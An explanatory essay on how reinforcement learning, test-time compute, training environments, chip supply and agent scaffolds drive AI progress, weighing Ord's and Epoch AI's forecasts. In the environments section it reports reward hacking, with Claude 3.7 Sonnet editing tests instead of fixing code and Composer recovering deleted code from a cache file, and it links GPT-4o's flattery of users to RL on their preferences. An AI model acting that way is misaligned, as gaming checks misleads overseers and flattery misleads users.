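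Ord's rule is that matching the gain from any increase in test-time compute requires increasing RL compute by the square of that factor. Ten times as much RL compute should therefore help about as much as three times (√10) as much thinking per question. As a check, Ord notes that o3 had ten times as much RL compute as o1 and needs about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker support because Ord infers GPT-5's RL compute from the same rule.

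His cost argument follows from adding RL compute to pretraining compute, with pretraining set at 1:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

Each row has ten times the RL compute of the row above and, by Ord's rule, adds the same improvement. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, the tenfold increase to o3 raised total training compute by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten.

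Ord also estimates how much RL compute must grow to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies suggested that test-time compute must grow about 1,000-fold to match such a step, and Ord squares this to get a millionfold increase for RL. He estimates that companies had already achieved a millionfold increase by November 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training, but another would multiply the total cost by a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would take a million new data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which companies would have to rely on models thinking for longer.

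### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, doing so is often more efficient than further RL training. But RL also lets models do tasks that they previously couldn't do however long they thought, including many of METR's tasks.

Epoch objects that Ord reads his slopes from a few points on graphs without numbers on the compute axis. The objection is only partly fair, because OpenAI also published a version of the o1 graph that marks relative compute and confirms the hundredfold range. Outsiders still don't know the absolute amounts of compute or what else changed between runs, and the graphs cover only one maths competition.

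Epoch puts more weight on better algorithms, which it thinks have probably made RL more efficient since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise while RL was a tiny part of its costs. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO for the same increase in compute, by Epoch's reading. (It adds that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, which makes longer thinking less of a burden.)

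If better algorithms doubled the slope of Ord's line, scaling RL would work as well as scaling test-time compute, and a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times as much RL compute instead of a million times as much. RL's share of total compute has little room left to grow, so RL compute can now grow only about as fast as the total. At 4x a year, a thousandfold increase takes five years and a millionfold increase takes ten. At Todd's slower rate of 3x, they take 6.3 and 12.6 years. Larger pretraining runs would add to these gains, since growth in total compute allows more pretraining as well as more RL.

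Epoch's reply therefore weakens Ord's claim that RL can't deliver even one more step of this size, but it doesn't affect his cost calculation. The 1,000-fold figure is uncertain because it comes from studies published in 2021 and 2023, before reasoning models existed. The great improvement in models since Ord wrote doesn't settle the dispute, because he had allowed for another jump or two and pretraining runs apparently grew again in the same period.

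### RL scaling curves

Khatri and colleagues tried to do for RL what Chinchilla did for pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters learning to solve maths problems. They held back 1,000 problems and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at these that succeeded. For a fixed model and set of training problems, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

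*R(C)* = *R₀* + (*A* − *R₀*) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R(C)* is the pass rate after *C* units of RL compute, *R₀* is the starting pass rate, and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *C*_mid is the compute that gives half the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. In one comparison, *B* was about 2 for ScaleRL, the team's best method. At that value, the model needs only nine times as much compute (81^(1/2) = 9) to go from a tenth of its total gain to nine tenths, after which more compute adds little.

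The ceiling depended on the method. ScaleRL's was a pass rate of 0.61, with a margin of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer was enough to raise an earlier method's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular adjustments made learning faster but hardly changed the ceiling. The study therefore supports Epoch's point that algorithms matter, but it adds a limit that is missing from both Ord's straight lines and Epoch's steeper ones.

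Companies can raise the ceiling on RL performance, but this often requires more of another driver. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger model beat the small one's results with a sixth of the RL compute. Rush similarly reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL. Forecasters who project pretraining and RL separately will miss how much RL results depend on pretraining.

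The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly forecast the result at 100,000. Cheng and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with two runs, nearly doubling the compute used for the fit, and compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The two formulas were almost indistinguishable at first. As training continued, the run on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both formulas were less reliable for coding and planning than for maths. Accurate forecasts over a twofold or threefold increase in compute are useful for managing a training run but are little help in predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase.

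### The supply of training environments

To use more RL compute, companies also need more tasks. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the result. The model attempts the task in an environment, which is the software it can act in, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website. A typical coding task is to fix a bug so that a set of tests passes.

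Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices put a task at $200 to $2,000. Copies of simple websites cost about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. Mechanize, which makes environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task during RL. At that rate, $10 billion of RL compute would need about 4.2 million tasks, which would cost between $0.8 billion and $8.3 billion at the interviewees' usual prices. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

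Spending is still far below that. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's research compute was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026. For now, quality is a tighter limit than money. Barber and Denain heard that companies can find experts to write tasks, but struggle to manage them and check their work as they hire more of them.

Bad graders lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended work. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the tests instead of fixing the code. Training then reinforces the cheating, so extra compute can make the model worse at the real task.

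Automation can supply more tasks. One project automatically filtered 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub down to 21,336 usable tasks, or under 5%. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes another method, in which an agent removes a feature from working software and the model being trained has to rebuild it. The software's own tests check the result. Cursor used 25 times more synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 than for its predecessor, because the model was already solving most of its training problems. But as the model improved, it found workarounds, once recovering deleted code from a leftover cache file.

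Longer tasks give weaker feedback for the same compute. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and earn a single score, which makes it hard to tell which step went wrong. Cursor inserts written hints at the point of an error to give the model more specific feedback, but this requires identifying the error first.

### Work that is hard to check

Tasks such as business strategy and writing have no answer key. Developers can still use RL on them by having another model grade each attempt against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. OpenAI recruited more than 260 doctors to write rubrics for a test of medical answers, and similar rubrics can provide rewards for training. This method relies on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Human approval can also be a poor basis for rewards, and Patel and Kourabi partly blame GPT-4o's habit of flattering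 users on RL that rewarded users' preferences.

Companies would need fewer rubrics if skills learned on checkable problems transferred to other work. 80,000 Hours points out that o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, experts rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a professional's in about 71% of cases. But companies now buy training tasks in finance, medicine and office software, so success in these fields may come from direct practice rather than transfer. GDPval also supplies clear instructions and the necessary documents, which real jobs often don't.

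The controlled evidence for transfer is less favourable. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tests one got better and the other worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not its results on every other test. Most of these other tests had checkable answers, so transfer to work that is harder to check could be weaker still. However, the models were small, their training was short, and companies train on a much wider mix of tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others, which may be why demand is moving towards coding and office work.

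If transfer stays this uneven, companies will have to build tasks and graders for one profession after another. Progress on hard-to-check work would then depend on how quickly experts can describe good work in a form a grader can apply, and more chips would do little to speed that up.

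## Spending more compute on each answer

Besides changing a model's parameters through reinforcement learning, a company can get better answers by letting a trained model use more compute on each question. A model performs about two FLOP per active parameter for each token it writes, so an answer takes roughly 2 × active parameters × tokens FLOP. This test-time compute increases when the model writes more tokens or when several copies of it work on the same question.

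### Longer reasoning, more attempts, more agents

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it break a problem up and catch some of its own mistakes. Scores often rise by a similar number of points each time the model uses ten times as many tokens, as o1's did on AIME, but the gains eventually shrink. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that scores levelled off in every group. In most periods, the run with the most tokens didn't get the highest score. But the token count at which scores peak has generally grown, so newer models can make use of longer reasoning.

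A model can also try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, 14 attempts give a 51% chance of at least one right answer, and 45 give a 90% chance. But someone still has to pick out the right answer. This is easy when a program can test the code or verify a formal proof, and in such cases *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) found that up to a million times more compute per problem could be useful. When answers were hard to check, the useful increase was at most about 28-fold. Errors in checking also limit the benefit of more attempts. If a model is right 1% of the time and the checker passes 1% of wrong answers, about half of the answers that pass are wrong,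 however many attempts the model makes.

Without a way to check answers, a developer can have the model answer the same question many times and use the most common answer. This works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

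Parallel agents divide a task instead of repeating it. One copy of the model splits up the work, others do the parts, and the first combines the results. This mainly saves time, and how much depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. If a fifth of the work has to happen in order, even an unlimited number of agents can finish at most five times as fast as one agent.

### How much longer reasoning explains

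The first reasoning models performed better both because RL had improved them and because they wrote far more before answering. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separates the two effects for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by comparing it with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, widely known as Sonnet 3.6, which he assumes was its base model.

Ord plots Sonnet 3.7's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it used and draws a line through the points. He uses the line to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score if it wrote only as much as Sonnet 3.6. He attributes the difference between that score and Sonnet 3.6's to RL, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning. The gains below are in percentage points, on two sets of competition maths problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

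| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, Sonnet 3.7 used up to 30 times as many tokens, at up to 30 times the cost per use. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to RL. They measured RL's share with Sonnet 3.7's thinking turned off, but Ord points out that its answers in that mode were still about twice as long as Sonnet 3.6's.

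This comparison covers only one pair of models from one company. Scores also can't keep rising in a straight line as they approach 100%, though Ord still attributes most of the gain to longer reasoning when he fits S-shaped curves. The split is also somewhat artificial, because RL taught the model to make use of long reasoning. Without that training, Sonnet 3.6 would not have gained 45 points on AIME just by writing more.

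Comparing many models over time gives a different result. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark scores with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025, looking at models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. With the cost of running the test held fixed, progress was about half as fast on GPQA but only about 15% slower on AIME. On AIME, models with a budget of $0.10 were about three months behind those with $1.00. Longer reasoning can therefore explain nearly all of one model's jump on a maths test but little of the progress over the next year, because later models reach the same score with less reasoning.

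### The exchange rate with training

If more test-time compute can make up for less training, a developer can reach a given score with different combinations of the two. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated this trade-off in 2023, before reasoning models existed, from techniques such as repeated sampling and the search that game-playing programs use.

| Type of task | Saving in training compute | Extra compute per answer |
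|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10x | 10x to 100x |
| Tasks that split into steps or easier parts | 100x | 100x to 1,000x |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 1,000x to 10,000x | 100,000x to 1,000,000x |

They expected few economically important tasks to fall into the last row, having seen such large savings only in coding problems and formal mathematics.

Ruiloba Portilla's newer estimate is similar. To score 70% on GPQA, models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. The article gives this increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but its token counts imply only 14-fold, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Total compute probably rises by less than the token count, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as Chinchilla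 recommends, compute per token falls by a factor of 3.2 and total compute rises about 4.5-fold. The comparison is rough because it mixes models from different dates, and newer models perform better for the same training compute.

Test-time compute seems to substitute least well for training compute on hard tasks. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b and released both open models on the same day. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test. A company can therefore use test-time compute to get an early version of its next model's capabilities, but it may still need the next model for the hardest problems.

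### A cost that recurs with every use

A company trains a model once and can spread the cost over all its users. It pays for test-time compute again with every answer. If training costs *F*, the model gives *n* answers and each takes *c* to produce, the average cost of an answer is

*F/n* + *c*.

Suppose that training costs $1 billion, the model gives 100 billion answers and each takes one cent to produce. The average cost is two cents, half of it for training. Doubling the training budget raises the average to three cents, and finding twice as many customers brings it back to two. If the model instead writes 30 times as many tokens per answer, the average cost rises to 31 cents, and extra customers hardly reduce it.

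More compute per answer also means the same chips can run fewer copies of the model at once. Ord concludes that the first AI systems to match humans could be very expensive to run. A forecast that AI will be able to do some job by 2028 could then mean either that one laboratory can run such a system at great expense or that millions of people can afford to use it.

These two claims require different measurements. METR (2026) distinguishes between the score a model reaches once further spending stops helping and the least money needed to reach a chosen score. The first shows whether a model can do the task at any reasonable price. METR's original time horizons measure this, because METR gave models enough tokens for their success rate to level off. The second shows how widely people could use the ability, and it is undefined until some model reaches the chosen score.

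AI can remain cheap relative to people even as bills grow, because models now attempt longer tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the best models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. If 3% is the price of one attempt and half of the attempts fail, each success costs about 6% of the human price, plus the cost of checking, so AI would still be much cheaper. For tasks within a model's time horizon, reliability is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than price.

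### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI argues that even a high initial cost doesn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the bill fell about threefold instead of ninefold. A threefold fall in eight months is

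3^(12/8) = 5.2x a year,

which is at the low end of the 5x to 10x a year that Epoch gives as a very rough general trend.

Developers lower prices by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reason more briefly and using chips that deliver more computation per dollar. Epoch warns that the decline in prices may slow, because below some size a model probably can't be a capable agent however well it imitates a larger one. Small models trained by imitation also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other use, so the fall in the price of a given benchmark score may exaggerate how much cheaper real work has become.

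Gundlach and colleagues also find that, among the models with the best combinations of score and price, the cost of reaching a given score fell steeply, by 5.3x a year on GPQA and 11.7x on AIME. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified it fell 4.7x a year, but that estimate uses only 13 data points and has a 90% interval of 0.7x to 32x, so the cost may not have fallen at all. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by 3x to 18x a year. Both trends can hold at once. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next record takes 100 times as much inference, running the new record holder costs ten times as much as running the old one did.

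Later estimates vary even more. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that costs fall 13x a year, based on the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Ruiloba Portilla calculated a median of 73x for reaching a given score on a combined index of benchmarks. Weighting the same trends by their precision gave an average of 32,000x, but leaving out a single score level reduced that to 27x.

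*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the whole market instead of the cheapest model. Using 21,024 posted prices and a scale of model quality, Zhu estimates that the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% (1.7x) a year from January 2025 to July 2026. All of the decline came from new models that were better than their predecessors but cost about the same.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it uses. The November version of the study withdraws the first version's result because the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices, so Zhu says they can't test the 13x figure. The study does show that tracking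 the price of completed tasks across the market requires counting tokens every month.

Suppose that a new ability first costs 100 times what most users would pay. The delay before they can afford it depends on which of these rates continues:

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year | Time to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Price per token across the market | 1.7x | 9 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Rough trend for a fixed ability | 5x to 10x | 2 to 2.9 years |
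| Gundlach and colleagues | A given score on GPQA or AIME | 5.3x or 11.7x | 2.8 or 1.9 years |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cheapest way to a given performance | 13x | 1.8 years |
| Ruiloba Portilla | A given score on a combined index (median) | 73x | 1.1 years |

A buyer can switch to the cheapest model that does the job, so the estimates of 5x to 13x are more relevant to this delay than Zhu's average. They suggest a delay of about two to three years for work that resembles the benchmarks, and possibly longer for other work.

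### Whether there are enough chips

Wide use also depends on enough hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world could produce with the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of all AI computing power. It assumes all the chips run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters.

To write a token, the chips have to read from memory both the model's parameters and stored data about all the text so far. Many users can share one reading of the parameters, but each user's text needs its own. Long inputs also take more calculation, so total output falls steeply as requests get longer:

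| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Typical use | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | Coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | Long agent sessions | 0.5 billion |

Epoch estimates demand at 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens per second, about what the world's software engineers would need if those who use AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or Apple. Epoch expects capacity to grow 3.4x a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has grown about 10x a year. At those rates, demand rises 2.9x a year relative to supply. For coding agents, demand would overtake supply in about five months at the high estimate and just over three years at the low one. For long sessions, the high estimate already exceeds supply. Long sessions are increasingly important because agents working in many steps over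 long texts now account for most of the work of running models, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026).

The 10x figure is weak evidence of demand for large models in particular. The number of tokens processed can't keep growing 10x a year on capacity that grows 3.4x a year unless providers use less compute per token or take chips from other work. Some of the recorded growth probably came from smaller and more efficient models, as Epoch acknowledges.

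In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while computing power had grown only 2.6x. The capacity estimate uses a new index, introduced in *Inference Performance Index* (2026), which accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as FLOP per second. A forecaster who used only computing power would have underestimated the growth in capacity by almost half. But even at 4.6x a year, capacity would fall behind demand that grows 10x.

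Epoch expects a shortage to raise the price of large models. They would then be used mainly for well-paid work such as coding, while other users would move to smaller models that improve quickly. Anthropic has already reduced its users' quotas at busy times. Zhu's estimate of the quality-adjusted price stopped falling between January and July 2026. A shortage could cause this, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a continued decline.

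In October, Epoch AI argued that the data centres companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. But if each agent needs 30 times as much compute per step, the same chips can run only a thirtieth as many agents. A forecaster who assumes both a huge number of agents and record levels of compute for every answer is counting the same chips twice.

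## Agent scaffolds and long tasks

Most long tasks depend on information that a model can get only by acting. To fix a bug, for example, it has to open files, run the program and see what happens. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs an agent scaffold, also called a harness, to carry out the instructions it writes.

### The agent loop

The scaffold first sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model makes a plan and writes a request to use one of the tools, perhaps to run a program's tests. The scaffold runs the tests and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then revises its plan and makes another request. This loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or uses up its token budget.

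The model's parameters don't change during this work, so the model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. When the record of a long task outgrows the window, the scaffold has to drop the oldest part, save notes elsewhere or replace the record with a summary, which developers call compaction.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes two of the scaffolds behind its time horizons. ReAct is little more than the loop above. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model advise on strategy, others propose actions, and still others compare the proposals so the scaffold can carry out the best one. Triframe uses this extra test-time compute to make each action more reliable.

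The scaffold can trigger a check, but the model has to detect any mistakes. It also has to make sensible plans, choose which notes to keep and identify when the work is finished.

### Reliability over many steps

If an agent completes each step with probability *p* and a task has *n* steps, it completes the whole task with probability *p^n*.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
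| 90% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

Cutting the error rate tenfold lets the agent attempt about ten times as many steps at the same overall success rate. 80,000 Hours uses the 20-step case to explain why agents can seem useless at a kind of task and then quickly become very useful.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that any failure ruins the task. But agents recover from some errors. If an agent gets 90% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes 82% of 20-step tasks. Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the later error rate of models that didn't reason before acting, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 was still fairly accurate after 100 turns.

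### Ord's half-life and the evidence against it

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. If its 50% time horizon is *h*, its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

*S(t)* = 2^(−*t/h*),

so *h* works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet METR had measured about 0.25. The data for humans fitted less well. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

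He withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton (2026) had fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which can be written as

*S(t)* = 2^(−(*t/h*)^*k*).

A value of *k* = 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, and a lower *k* means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and 0.37 for humans. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two formulas give very different results away from that point:

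| | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 6% | 20% |

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length 22 months after the 50% horizon with a constant failure rate, and about three years after when *k* is 0.6. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

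The failure rate may only appear to fall because the average mixes easier and harder tasks. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate falls by 22% between one-hour and two-hour tasks but by only 7% between ten-hour and eleven-hour tasks, because by then it is failing nearly all the harder ones. The failure rate appears to decline even though it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's are compatible with a failure rate that stays constant or even rises during each task.

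Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether a model's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task of length *t* is as likely as succeeding once at a similar task of length 2*t*. Zhao compared these probabilities in METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling rate in any model. For five leading models on METR's original tasks, the results suggested a rising rate. But on the January 2026 tasks, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. If long tasks are harder per minute from the start, the data would look the same as if the failure rate rose during the task.

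The constant rate is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for tasks near the 50% horizon. But a forecast of when companies could leave agents unsupervised depends on much higher success rates, where the choice of formula can shift the date by years.

### How much scaffolds have added

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure scaffolds as a driver of AI capabilities. It expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with a scaffold as a model trained with *C′* does without one, the gain is *C′/C*. An agent called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a coding test. If training compute grows 4x a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. But LATS used about 80 times as much compute per problem. Davidson and colleagues used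 other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate.

Newer comparisons differ on how much the choice of scaffold matters. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on assistant tasks that involve web searches and files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, and by 14 points when those runs counted as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but among Anthropic's models, Opus had the largest gap on these tasks once the faulty runs were excluded. The comparison is limited because the simplest scaffold had different web tools and Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode.

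Other tests found smaller effects from changing the scaffold. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a common scaffold and in its own company's scaffold. The gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. The models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which makes the gap between models large. METR found no significant difference when it replaced its own scaffolds with Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and Codex for GPT-5.

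The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the real-world progress of late 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart misses it. METR's comparison is good evidence against this for tasks that an agent does alone, but weaker evidence about everyday programming, because these products are designed for users who check in and correct the agent as it works.

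A new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves, even when average scores are similar. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that on one web-browsing benchmark, the same models ranked in very different orders under different scaffolds. Forecasters should therefore be cautious about trend lines that use a different scaffold for each model.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A recent example is GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another, both published on the same day in September 2026.

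ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compact long records. The table gives the scores on the semi-private games, with total costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
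|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

With these features, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort without them, and it cost less to run. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

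Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement. Forecasters who attribute the whole rise to 99.9% to the change of model would overestimate how fast models are improving.

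The two scores also help explain why other studies disagree. A more elaborate scaffold may add little if the existing one already gives the model suitable tools and a usable memory, but repairing a scaffold that discards something the model needs can add tens of points.

### A lasting driver or a one-off gain?

A repair like this can happen only once. Later models may also stop needing a scaffold's help. Anthropic found that scaffolds improved Claude's work on web design and long coding projects well beyond what it achieved unaided, but that both efforts eventually reached limits. According to BestHub's *From Code Writing to Continuous Development*, a summary of Anthropic's work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed the scaffold to hand long jobs to a fresh copy of the model, while compaction was enough for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

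New models can also make new scaffolds worthwhile. Davidson and colleagues noted that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's features raised Sol's score by 25 points and the stronger Astra's by 37, though on different sets of games. AI systems can now write scaffolds too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI-written scaffolds often helped GPT-5.4-mini outscore an unaided GPT-5.4 on tests of social reasoning, though a scaffold based on human ideas did better.

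Scaffolding therefore looks like a series of one-off gains that stronger models keep making possible. Unlike training compute, it has no measured growth rate. To estimate one, researchers would have to run the same model in each year's best scaffold.

Even that would not fully separate scaffolds from RL. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so the models learn to rely on both. Removing these features takes away part of the scaffold but also puts the model in conditions it wasn't trained for. Training can also replace work that a scaffold used to do. 80,000 Hours reports that companies have recently used RL to reward cooperation between agents, which a scaffold would otherwise have to organise.

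When the effect of one change depends on another, how much of the improvement is attributed to each depends on which came first. If the 25-point gain for Sol also held on the semi-private games, the scaffold would account for 25 points of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% if it changed before the model, and 37 if it changed afterwards. The time-horizon trend already includes gains from both scaffolds and RL, so a forecaster who extends it and then adds an allowance for better scaffolds would count some of the same progress twice.

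### Work that takes weeks and has no clear specification

Agents remain weaker at tasks that are loosely specified or require a lot of background knowledge. A software engineer has to find out what colleagues want, remember why the team rejected an earlier design and decide which of two conflicting requests matters more. Often nobody has written this information down, so a scaffold can't retrieve it.

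In early 2025 Thane Ruthenis argued in *A Bear Case* that elaborate scaffolds brought almost no improvement, and that agents still broke down on complex code and got stuck in loops when they played games. Agents have since improved at both. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has finished Pokémon FireRed using only the images on screen, and the best agents complete week-long software tasks. His objection that METR's tasks are unrealistically clean is stronger. METR has found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its set, which suggests that agents do worse on messy work but are still improving at it. But even those tasks are self-contained and automatically scored.

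Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, raised a related objection in December 2025. As 80,000 Hours summarises it, AI systems won't be able to learn most jobs until they can keep learning as they work (continual learning) and can learn each thing from far less experience. He expects both to require a major breakthrough. People usually get much better at a job over their first six months, whereas a model starts its hundredth task for a company with the same parameters as its first, plus whatever notes the scaffold has kept.

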